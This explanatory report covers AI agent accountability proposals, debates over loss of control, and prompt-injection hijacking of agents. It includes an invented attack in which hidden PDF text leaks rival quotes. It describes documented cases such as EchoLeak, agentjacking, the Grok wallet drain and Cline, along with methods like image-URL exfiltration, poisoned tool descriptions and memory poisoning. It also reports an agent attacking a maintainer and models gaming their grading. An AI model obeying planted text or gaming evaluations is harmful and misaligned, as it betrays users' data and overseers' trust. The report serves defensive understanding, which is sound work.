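Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable, their ownership traceable and their operators liable, and a requirement that online platforms enforce them. The matplotlib case illustrates the potential uses and limits of each rule.

Shambaugh had already worked out that the account belonged to an AI agent, so an identifier that only marked it as one would have added little. He needed one that linked the account to a person. A platform could keep the operator's name private and release it after a serious complaint, much as a vehicle registry does, which would protect people with good reasons to stay anonymous. But an operator who wants to hide can leave the identifier off, and people can run openly available models on their own computers, where no AI company can add one. Platforms would therefore have to detect and block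 unmarked agents, and some agents will pass for human users.

Registration adds a central record, but it also requires deciding who must register. Under Zittrain's analogy, a hobbyist's agent that fixes small bugs looks like a bicycle. Neither its size nor its purpose would have been a reason to review it before it attacked someone.

Expiry dates work best for agents that their operators have forgotten. For example, the scaffolding could stop the loop after a week unless the operator renewed it. An expiry date could have shortened the six days in which the matplotlib agent kept running, but it would not have prevented the attack, which came within hours. Expiry also has to cover whatever the agent sets up, because scheduled jobs can restart an agent after its main loop has ended. The matplotlib operator had told the agent to create scheduled reminders for almost everything and to manage them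 itself. Passwords and access tokens that expire are more robust, because the mail service or bank enforces the expiry without relying on the operator's software.

Liability gives operators a reason to pay attention, and courts can apply existing law when the operator is known. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, quoted by Ahmed, calls this kind of excuse "accountability laundering".

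Agents make it harder to decide who is at fault. The operator of the matplotlib agent said they had not told it to attack anyone. Under a negligence rule, the operator would be liable only if it was careless to let the agent answer strangers unsupervised. Under strict liability, the operator would pay however careful they had been, which is simpler for victims but could ruin a hobbyist over an error in a company's model. Developers might share the cost, but this agent used models from several of them, and someone would have to establish which model wrote the post. None of this helps a victim who cannot find the operator, so liability depends on having some way to identify operators.

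### Could an agent become unstoppable?

An agent's operator can stop it by ending its processes, as Yue did, or by withdrawing its passwords, and the company that runs the model can cut off the agent's access to it. To keep running despite these measures, an agent would need computers that its operator does not control, a capable model to run on them, money to pay for them, and the skill to move to other computers whenever people found it. Something would also have to make it try, either a goal it had picked up in training or an instruction from a person.

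Bengio's 2025 edition reported broad agreement that AI systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control. Some experts thought such a loss implausible within the next several years, while others thought it likely. The 2026 edition recorded only early signs of those abilities, and it came out before the incidents of that summer.

In those incidents, agents worked for many hours without help and got past obstacles. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account and tried to find money to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider. But it did all this to finish its exercise, and it did not copy itself to other machines. The software repository's security systems removed its package after about an hour.

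In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, nevertheless warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The cheating that AISI and Gray Swan measured supports the claim that models game the grading, but it does not establish that such models would resist being shut down. The three-year period is Christiano's judgement, which no experiment has tested.

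Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much less alarmed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that ability alone does not give an AI system power, and that organisations can limit its power with familiar methods such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. The 2026 incidents partly support both sides. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, which suggests that ordinary controls work. But some of the best-resourced AI companies had not applied those controls properly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will maintain such controls as agents become more capable and more numerous.

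### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, think developers should not take that risk. They sort AI systems into five levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program, and at the third, it chooses which tool to use and how. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides when to continue and when to stop, but people still determine which functions it has. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, so it is no longer limited to the functions people gave it.

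Mitchell and colleagues then examined how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, safety, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But errors also build on one another over many steps, and an agent that can write and run any code could override human control. They gave particular weight to safety because safety failures can kill people. They concluded that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

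The main objection is that an agent's autonomy matters less than what it has access to. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematics problem after 650 failed ideas, while the person overseeing it offered little more than encouragement. That agent worked largely on its own and endangered nobody. Andrew, however, was exchanging messages with his agent throughout the gym episode, and a stranger still lost a place. Human control can also be weak in practice, as when Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Programming agents already write and run new code every day, so banning everything at the top level would rule out some of the most useful agents.

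Mitchell and colleagues answer the last point in their definition of full autonomy, which refers to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", so a programming agent in a secure sandbox would not count. This makes the proposal more practical, but safety then depends on the sandbox as well as on the person in charge. Some of Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet when they were not supposed to be, and the company took about six months to discover this.

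## How does an attacker hijack an agent?

In a hijacking, an outsider deliberately uses an agent's access for their own purposes, often using only planted text like the hidden line on the Lisbon hotel page. By contrast, nobody attacked the agents that deleted Summer Yue's emails or broke into real companies during tests.

### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page the agent has just opened and the model's own earlier reasoning, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but that they also follow a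 stranger's instructions if those reach them.

The scaffolding labels each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models not to follow instructions in tool output. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they mark. A model learns from examples how much weight to give them, and nothing outside the model stops it from acting on text that carries the wrong label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

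Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models keep track of the labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then labelled messages from real users as tool output. In four models, the style of these messages outweighed the label, and the classifier still rated them 76% to 88% likely to be user text and at most 20% likely to be tool output.

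This confusion also predicted hijacking. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the agent complied 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Only the text around the command varied, but that text may have influenced the agent in other ways too. The four models tested were of moderate size, and the largest models may keep better track of who wrote what.

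### Why SQL injection has a fix

Software engineers have dealt with a similar attack, SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Many websites store their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor types a name into a search box, a carelessly written site pastes the name into a command and sends the command to the database. An attacker can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it.

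The standard fix is the parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text, and supplies the text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to look up, whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted material. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the comparison too far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, argues that a language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query. A database handles commands differently from values, whereas a model only predicts the next token.

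David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV instructing the system to approve them, an attack known as prompt injection. The developer can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions inside CVs, and both make the attack less likely to work. But both impose a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology does not have, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

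David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone without access to a system tricks a program that has access into using it for them. Engineers can usually fix this fault in an ordinary program. With a language model, David C thinks they should assume that the trick will sometimes work, use conventional software to limit the damage, and keep models out of jobs where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

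The claim that a full fix may never come is an unproven judgement about how current models work. Researchers are looking for ways to let a model use text as information without letting that text change its goals or permissions. Until they succeed, it is safer to follow David C's advice.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes two further differences that matter in practice. SQL injection mostly affects the database, while a hijacked agent can misuse anything its permissions cover. A database also responds the same way to the same input, but a model may ignore a planted instruction once and follow it the next time. Attackers therefore can't fully rely on their text, but a single test in which it failed isn't enough for defenders to conclude much.

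### From planted text to stolen data

People first thought of prompt injection as something a user did to a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect injection, in which the user is the victim. They built test assistants that could search, read and send email, and store notes, and they also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat through text hidden in a web page. They compared letting a model read untrusted text to letting a computer run untrusted code.

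They also found that an attacker could state a goal and leave the details to the model. In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The model made small talk about the user's plans and job, and eventually asked whether he wrote under his own name.

In this invented example of an attack on an agent, a school needs a new roof and has asked three firms for quotes.

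1. One firm emails its quote as a PDF. Below the price it has added a paragraph in white type on a white background. The paragraph is written like an office instruction, and asks for the competing quotes to go out with the acknowledgement.
2. The school's business manager asks her agent to read the three quotes in her mailbox, enter the prices in a spreadsheet and acknowledge each quote by email.
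3. The agent opens the PDF. The scaffolding extracts the text and discards the colours, so the hidden paragraph reaches the model looking just like the rest of the quote.
4. The model takes the paragraph to be part of its task. It writes a polite reply to the firm and attaches the other two quotes. The mail program sends the reply, because the manager has allowed the agent to send email.
5. The agent reports that it has entered three prices and acknowledged three quotes, which is true. Two days later the firm sends a revised quote, £200 below the cheapest of its rivals.

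The firm never learned the manager's password or accessed the school's computers. The mail program and the PDF reader worked normally. If the agent had also been able to pay bills, a similar paragraph could have given it the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and the school would have lost money instead of information. The attack would have failed if the model had ignored the paragraph, or if the manager had checked the attachments before the reply went out.

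Brodt and colleagues divide these attacks into up to seven stages. The attacker first gets the text in front of the model, and may then need to overcome its safety training, explore the system, gain lasting access, set up remote control and spread to other systems before reaching the final goal. The attack in the roofing firm example needed only the first and last stages. Agents routinely attach files to emails, so the request gave the model no obvious reason to refuse.

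### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. The school's agent met all three conditions, since the rival quotes were private, the firm's PDF was untrusted, and the agent could send the quotes out in its reply. If the agent could have filled in the spreadsheet but not contacted anyone, it might still have followed the hidden paragraph, but the quotes would have stayed in the school.

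An agent can leak stolen data in ways much less obvious than sending an email. To display a picture, a program requests it from a web address, and an attacker can have the agent write stolen text into that address. Whoever runs the server can then read the text. A link works the same way if the user clicks on it. An agent without permission to send email may therefore still be able to leak data.

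A single tool can meet all three conditions, as a mailbox does when it contains private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone. Users can also create the combination by accident when they connect tools that each seem safe but come from different suppliers. No supplier sees the whole arrangement, so Willison thinks users have to avoid the combination themselves.

His three conditions cover data theft, but an attacker can do other kinds of harm without meeting all three. If an agent reads untrusted content, an attacker can use it to destroy files when it has permission to delete them, or to commit fraud when it can make payments. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give users slanted answers, which required neither private data nor a way to send data out. All these attacks depend on untrusted content, which is the hardest condition to remove because people use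 agents largely to read what other people wrote.

### Where attackers put the text

The attack came through a web page in eight of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues collected, more than through any other route. One page can affect every agent that reads it, but the attacker has little control over whose agents those are. The 36 cases are prominent and mostly demonstrations by researchers, so they show which routes work but not how often criminals use them.

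An attacker who knows a person's email address can target them with an email or calendar invitation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked assistants built on Google's Gemini by putting instructions in invitation titles and email subject lines. The instructions took effect when the user asked an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up. Google has since added defences. An attacker can use shared documents in much the same way, and can also hide instructions in images if the model can read them.

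Programming agents read code, the comments in it and the problem reports that strangers file on public projects. These agents are attractive targets because they can run commands and often have access to passwords. Greshake and colleagues point out that automated tests won't catch an instruction in a comment, since comments have no effect on how a program runs.

Attackers can also hijack an agent through the descriptions of its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When an agent connects, each tool supplies a plain-language description that goes straight into the model's input. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) explains that the model cannot check this description and generally accepts it. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies descriptions that contain false rules about other tools, such as where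 all outgoing email has to go. An agent that follows such a rule misuses its genuine email program. It never has to run the malicious tool, so a log of the tools it used would not include the source of the attack.

An attacker can also hijack an agent through a skill, which is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular job such as making slides. Users often install skills written by strangers. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, note that a skill consists entirely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. Even a perfect method of separating instructions from data would therefore not help. The agent has to tell good instructions from bad ones, which can depend on facts outside the file. For example, an instruction to back up every document to a certain server is sensible if the user's employer runs the server, but the same instruction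 would let a stranger who ran the server steal the documents.

A skill written in good faith can also bring in text written by someone else. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey of 142,836 published skills that found 17,822 (about one in eight) referring to outside sources of instructions it classed as untrusted. Even a user who reads such a skill carefully before installing it can't know what those sources will contain later.

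### How memory makes a hijacking last

Most of these attacks end with the session, because the model starts the next one without the planted text. But many agents now have a memory, a store of facts and preferences that the software saves in one session and adds to the model's input in later ones. An attacker who gets an entry into that store can affect later sessions without reaching the agent again.

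Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, break the attack into three steps. The agent reads a document and saves a false memory about its user. In a later conversation, the software retrieves that memory because it seems relevant. The model then acts on it as if it were a preference the user had expressed. The attacker doesn't need to access the memory store or know what the later conversation will be about. The software typically retrieves an entry without checking where it came from, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), so the model can give a line from a stranger's web page the same weight as the user's own wishes.

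*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a preference could leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has dropped out of its input.

To test this, they planted an instruction in a single tool result and then had the agent do ordinary tasks, sometimes over dozens of sessions. Each session started afresh, so the instruction could reach the model only through memory. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. An agent that followed the instruction might also save a record of what it had done, and that record then contained the instruction too. A user who deletes the original entry may therefore leave copies behind.

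Companies already use the technique for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found 31 businesses whose "Summarize with AI" buttons also contained an instruction for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. These businesses were trying to bias the assistant's recommendations, but the same method could plant a false payment instruction.

An attack can persist in a weaker form even if the agent has no memory feature. A malicious email may sit in a mailbox for months and take effect each time a search returns it. Deleting the email ends that attack, but someone has to identify it first.

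### Hijacking and similar failures

Several other failures can have the same result as a hijacking, but they have different causes.

| Failure | What happens | How it might look at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | An outsider gets the agent to misuse its own access | A hidden paragraph makes the agent send out the rival quotes |
| Jailbreaking | The user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse | The manager talks the model into forging a safety certificate |
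| Ordinary malware | Malicious code runs on the victim's computer | An attachment installs a program that copies the quotes |
| Stolen credentials | An attacker logs in as the user | The roofing firm guesses the manager's password |
| Misjudgement | The agent makes a mistake that no attacker prompted | The agent attaches the wrong files |

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison worries that developers who do so will dismiss the danger of prompt injection because they assume the worst outcome is a chatbot embarrassing its company. The two can also occur together. If a planted instruction asks for something the model would normally refuse, it must also overcome the model's safety training, so Brodt and colleagues count jailbreaking as a stage of the same attack.

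The usual remedies for malware and stolen credentials do little against hijacking. A virus scanner looks for malicious code, but the paragraph in the roofing firm's PDF is ordinary English. Changing the password doesn't help, because the firm never had the old password and the agent will log in with the new one. These attacks can still overlap, since an attacker who hijacks a programming agent can use it to install malware.

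Some hijackings involve no planted text. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that other browser extensions could forge a mouse click that made Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, run one of its built-in tasks, such as reading the user's email. The agent did not check whether the click was real, which is a conventional software fault that can be fixed in the usual way.

Misjudgement is the hardest of these to distinguish from a hijacking afterwards. A log of actions would show the school's agent attaching two quotes to an email whether it was following instructions in a hidden paragraph or had picked the wrong files. To tell which had happened, an investigator would also need the text the agent had read. David C recommends that organisations consider keeping the model's full input and output as well as a record of its tool use.

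## Which hijackings have been documented?

Investigators rarely have the text that an agent read before it misbehaved, so the best-documented hijackings are attacks that researchers carried out. These attacks prove that a method works but cause no losses. Security companies have also found attack text on live websites, usually without learning whether any agent obeyed it. Only a few published cases involve real losses. In the largest, the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, it is unclear whether anyone hijacked an agent.

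| Case | Date | How the attacker reached the agent | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | An email | None (demonstration) |
| "Agentjacking" | June 2026 | A fake error report | None (demonstration) |
| Claude for Chrome | July 2026 | A mouse click forged by another browser extension | None (demonstration) |
| Payment lure and fake DeBank site | July 2026 | Hidden text on web pages | Unknown |
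| Nx | August 2025 | Malicious code in a software package | 2,349 passwords and keys, not all taken through agents |
| Cline | February 2026 | The title of a problem report | About 4,000 downloads of an altered program |
| Grok and Bankrbot | May 2026 | A message in Morse code | $150,000 to $200,000 |
| Binance | October 2026 | An intruder on an engineer's computer | $6.3 billion, with the AI tool's role unclear |

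### Demonstrations by researchers

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. Aim Security, which found the flaw, showed that an attacker needed only an employee's email address to exploit it. The employee did not have to open the attacker's message. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search retrieved the message along with confidential material, and the model followed the message's instructions. It put the confidential text in the web address of a picture, and the text leaked when the employee's browser automatically requested the picture.

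Microsoft had defences against each of these steps. One program looked for planted instructions, but the researchers got past it by writing the email as if to its human recipient and never mentioning AI. Copilot also removed links to outside sites, but missed an alternative way of writing them. The browser loaded pictures only from approved addresses, but some of those addresses belonged to Microsoft services that would forward a request to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published, and said the flaw had not affected any customers.

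The coding agents in the 2026 demonstration had more power than Copilot because they could run commands. Tenet Security, which specialises in protecting agents, called its attack "agentjacking". Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains how it worked. Many developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their websites and apps. Each website's code contains an address for sending these reports, and any visitor can copy it. Sentry considers the address safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read them.

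An attacker uses the address to submit a fake error report, formatted to look like Sentry's repair advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the fake report and runs the command in it with all the developer's permissions. In Tenet's tests, this happened even when the agent was instructed to ignore untrusted data. Sentry cannot simply refuse reports from strangers, because errors on a public website happen in visitors' browsers.

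Tenet found 2,388 organisations with addresses that an attacker could use. This figure is not a count of victims, and it probably overstates how many organisations were vulnerable, because the attack works only if developers connect an agent to Sentry and let the agent run commands.

Accounts of the test differ. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes more than 100 agents acting on fake errors "in controlled testing", and also confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. These figures are not equivalent, because one company may use several agents. But if even some of the agents were working for developers doing their normal jobs, Tenet carried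 out real hijackings with a harmless command, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory test.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and published its findings six days later. Sentry added a filter for malicious content, but SC Media notes that a broader fix is difficult while agents treat untrusted output as commands. Agentjacking, which Tenet presented as a new class of attack, used a new route through Sentry, but the method was indirect prompt injection, which researchers had described in 2023.

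The attack on Claude for Chrome used a forged click instead of planted text. Constantin reports that the security company Manifold Security needed only six lines of code to imitate the click and start one of the agent's nine built-in tasks. The attacker's browser extension needs permission to change only one website, claude.ai, and can then reach the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar through Claude.

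Anthropic had already addressed part of the problem in May, when it responded to an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, by limiting other extensions to a fixed set of tasks. Previously, they could send Claude any instruction. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that this fix did not restrict which extensions could request those tasks. Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports within a day and then closed them as resolved.

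Manifold found that the forged click still worked eight releases later. The Hacker News (2026) examined that version's code and confirmed the flaw, which had no patch as of 14 July. This outside confirmation matters because most claims about hijackings come only from the company that discovered them.

Manifold rated the flaw as high severity under the default settings, where Claude asks for approval before it carries out the forged request. It rated the flaw as critical for users who had turned approvals off, because Claude then reads the data without any visible sign. Users who are asked may still approve the forged request, since it looks like a normal request from Claude. In Anthropic's own experiment, most of the professional testers approved a command that was plainly dangerous. Hexnode (2026) found no public report of a real attack using the flaw as of 16 July.

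### Attack text on live websites

Criminals have to put their instructions where AI agents will find them, so researchers can look there too. Google searched copies of public web pages for malicious instructions aimed at AI systems. The number it found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The increase suggests that attackers are becoming more interested in the method. It does not show how common the method is, because a rise from 100 pages to 132 and a rise from 100,000 to 132,000 are both 32%. Google's search also covered only crawled pages, not emails or error reports, so it would have missed attacks like EchoLeak and agentjacking. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten malicious texts it had found on live sites. These help defenders recognise attacks but are too few to show how often agents encounter them.

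*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in more detail two campaigns found by Zscaler, also a security company. In each, the attackers manipulated search engines into ranking their site highly, so that an agent looking for information would be more likely to open it. They then hid instructions from human visitors by placing them outside the visible page or in the descriptive data that search engines read.

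One site imitated the documentation for a Python library, a collection of ready-made code. It told coding agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key, and explained how to send the money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The key was worthless. A user might easily overlook a $3 payment, and a spending limit meant to stop large thefts would let it through.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as authoritative and rank it first. An agent that followed them would recommend the site to its user, who might then trust it, but the agent would not lose any money itself. The instructions resemble those that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

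Finding such text does not show that any agent obeyed it, because an agent might never open the page or might ignore the text. Zscaler ran its own agent against the fake documentation in a sandbox, and the agent made the payment with only four of 26 models. The test shows that the lure could work on some agents, but Mascellino reports no payment by a real user's agent.

Cryptocurrency payments are usually public, so investigators could check whether the attacker's wallet had received any $3 payments. But a payment would not prove that an agent had sent it, because the same site also tried to cheat human developers.

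### Attacks that did damage

The clearest financial loss from a hijacking came in May 2026. xAI's chatbot Grok was linked to a cryptocurrency wallet from which an agent called Bankrbot could make transactions. An attacker sent a message in Morse code on the social network X, and the two systems transferred 3 billion DRB tokens out of the wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000.

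The attacker only had to send a message that the AI systems would interpret as an order, without breaking into the wallet or finding a fault in the software that runs the currency. Writing the message in Morse code may have helped it get past filters that look for suspicious words, since a language model can decode Morse code but a simple filter cannot.

The attacker wrote to the agents openly, but this was still hijacking because the wallet belonged to someone else. The OECD entry lists weak wallet permissions and weak control of prompts as causes, but it does not describe a fix. A wallet that allowed transfers only to approved recipients could have blocked the transfer regardless of how the models processed the message.

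The entry is a summary written by AI, and it gives a second, slightly different estimate of the loss, $155,000 to $180,000. It is good enough evidence that the theft happened and of roughly how much was stolen, but not of exactly how each system contributed.

Attackers have also used coding agents in supply chain attacks, in which they alter software that many people install. In August 2025 they published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a developer installed one, it looked for coding agents on the computer, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and instructed it to search for files likely to contain passwords, access keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The malicious code then used the victim's own account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to publish what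 it had collected.

GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords, counted 2,349 stolen passwords and keys. The malicious code collected some of them directly, so the agents accounted for only part of the loss. The service that distributed Nx removed the altered versions within hours, but developers still had to replace everything the attackers had taken.

The agents in the Nx attack gave the attackers little new access, because the malicious code was already running with the developer's permissions. The agents mainly saved the attackers from writing a good search program. A person who never installed a coding agent could still have lost passwords in the same attack.

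Planted text played a much larger part in the attack on Cline, a coding agent. Cline's developers used another agent, running on Claude, to sort problem reports, which anyone could file on GitHub. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan published a demonstration in which instructions in a report's title made the sorting agent run commands. He showed that an attacker could then steal the credentials that Cline's developers used to publish new versions.

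The developers quickly turned off the sorting agent but failed to cancel one of the credentials. Eight days after Khan's disclosure, someone used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent software Andrew used to book his gym classes. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours before Cline's developers withdrew it and cancelled the credential.

Khan concluded that someone had found his test and used the same method against Cline. If he is right, the attacker used a line of text in a public report to get unwanted software onto other people's computers, without first breaking into anything. The damage was small because OpenClaw is not malicious, but the attacker could have installed something much worse the same way.

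### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. The exchange's first public statement, *Security Incident Update*, said the next day that an engineer's laptop might have given the attacker access to the withdrawal system. It did not mention AI, but a longer report on 3 November did, and several news outlets then described the theft as an attack that used Binance's own AI.

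Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) give the sequence of events from that report:

1. In June an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded an altered software tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
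2. In September a different engineer, who was looking for a new job, had an online interview with a fictitious company. The interviewers gave him an assignment to download onto his work computer, and it contained malicious code.
3. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of two wallet developers. One was the engineer from the June incident, whose new computer held a credential for installing programs on Binance's systems.
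4. On 29 October they logged in to the other developer's computer, used the stolen credential to install a program of their own, and began to withdraw cryptocurrency. The first transfers took four minutes, and the last came nearly four hours later.

Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets and said it would repay its customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

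The AI tool appears only in the third step. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne mentions any instructions planted in material that the tool read. Neither explains what the tool was for, what it could access, or whether it was an agent.

Several explanations fit what Binance has disclosed. The attackers may have logged in to the tool as the engineer and used it for its normal purpose, such as running commands on colleagues' computers, which would be a case of stolen credentials. They may have altered the tool so that it sent malicious code to the people who used it, which would be ordinary malware. Or they may have planted text that the tool followed as instructions when the wallet developers used it, which would make this by far the most expensive hijacking on record. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access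 controls, but it would probably have done so in all three cases, so the rebuild does not show which explanation is correct.

On this evidence, the Binance incident was a theft in which intruders misused an AI tool, not a documented case of prompt injection. Investigators may be able to classify it more precisely if Binance publishes the tool's inputs and outputs from 20 October.

The size of the loss is also poor evidence of how dangerous the AI tool was. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, points out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step used conventional methods: an altered tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He still considers the case important as the first large incident in which the public record raises the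 question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

### What the record misses

Some hijackings probably never become public because the victims do not notice them. Stolen cryptocurrency is hard to miss unless the sum is small, but the theft of a document can go unnoticed because the original stays where it was. An employee whose assistant leaked data in the way EchoLeak allowed would have asked a routine question and seen a normal answer. Victims who do notice a problem may mistake the hijacking for a model error, especially if nobody kept the text the model had read.

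Others may keep quiet because reporting a hijacking could lose a company customers or cost an employee their job. Segal describes this problem in fake job interviews, where an employee who suspects that an assignment was malicious can't report it without admitting they looked for other work on a company laptop. He has no evidence that this delayed anything at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes. The same reasoning applies to someone who turned off an agent's permission prompts against company policy.

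The cases that become public come largely from companies that sell security. Aim Security, Tenet, Manifold, Forcepoint and Zscaler all benefit when potential customers worry about agents, and Tenet released a protective tool, Agent-JackStop, for the attack it had named. Their findings can still be true. Microsoft and Sentry both changed their products in response, which they would have had little reason to do if the attacks had not worked. But this commercial interest affects which findings get publicity and which numbers appear in the headlines. Tenet's figure of 2,388 exposed organisations sounds more alarming than the smaller and less certain number where an agent ran Tenet's code.

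Developers have the opposite interest. Anthropic closed the reports about Claude for Chrome as resolved while the forged click still worked. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is based on its own records. Outsiders usually cannot check either side's account. Claude for Chrome's code could be examined independently only because a browser extension runs on the user's computer, where anyone can read it.

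There is also no agreed count of hijackings. News reports are a poor substitute because several outlets may cover the same demonstration, as they did with agentjacking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but the monitor includes hazards that have not harmed anyone. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), for example, describes a new product, which the monitor lists because agents that can spend cryptocurrency might plausibly cause losses. Counting the monitor's entries would therefore give a product launch the same weight as the theft from the Grok wallet.

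Even a careful count of hijackings would depend on the definition. A count limited to cases where an agent obeyed planted text would include Cline but not Nx, where malicious code started the agents directly. A count of every attack that involved a victim's AI tools would include both, as well as Binance. Including Binance brings the known financial losses from the cases here to more than $6 billion. Without it, the only loss with a published dollar value is the $150,000 to $200,000 from the Grok wallet.

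## How often do hijacking attempts succeed, and what reduces them?

Researchers measure the success rate of hijacking attempts in simulated offices and banks, where they write the attacks themselves and can count every attempt. They cannot calculate it from published incidents, because failed attacks leave little trace.

### How a hijacking test works

A hijacking test pairs a normal task with a planted one. For the school's agent, the normal task would be the business manager's request to enter three prices in a spreadsheet and acknowledge the quotes. The planted task would be the instruction in the hidden paragraph to send out the rival quotes. The testers run the agent in a simulated mailbox, then score separately whether the prices are in the spreadsheet and whether the rival quotes went out.

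Over many such pairs, the first score gives the agent's utility, which is the share of normal tasks it completes. The second gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Testers need both, because an agent that refuses all work resists every attack but is useless. The school's agent would have scored well on utility while leaking the quotes in the same run.

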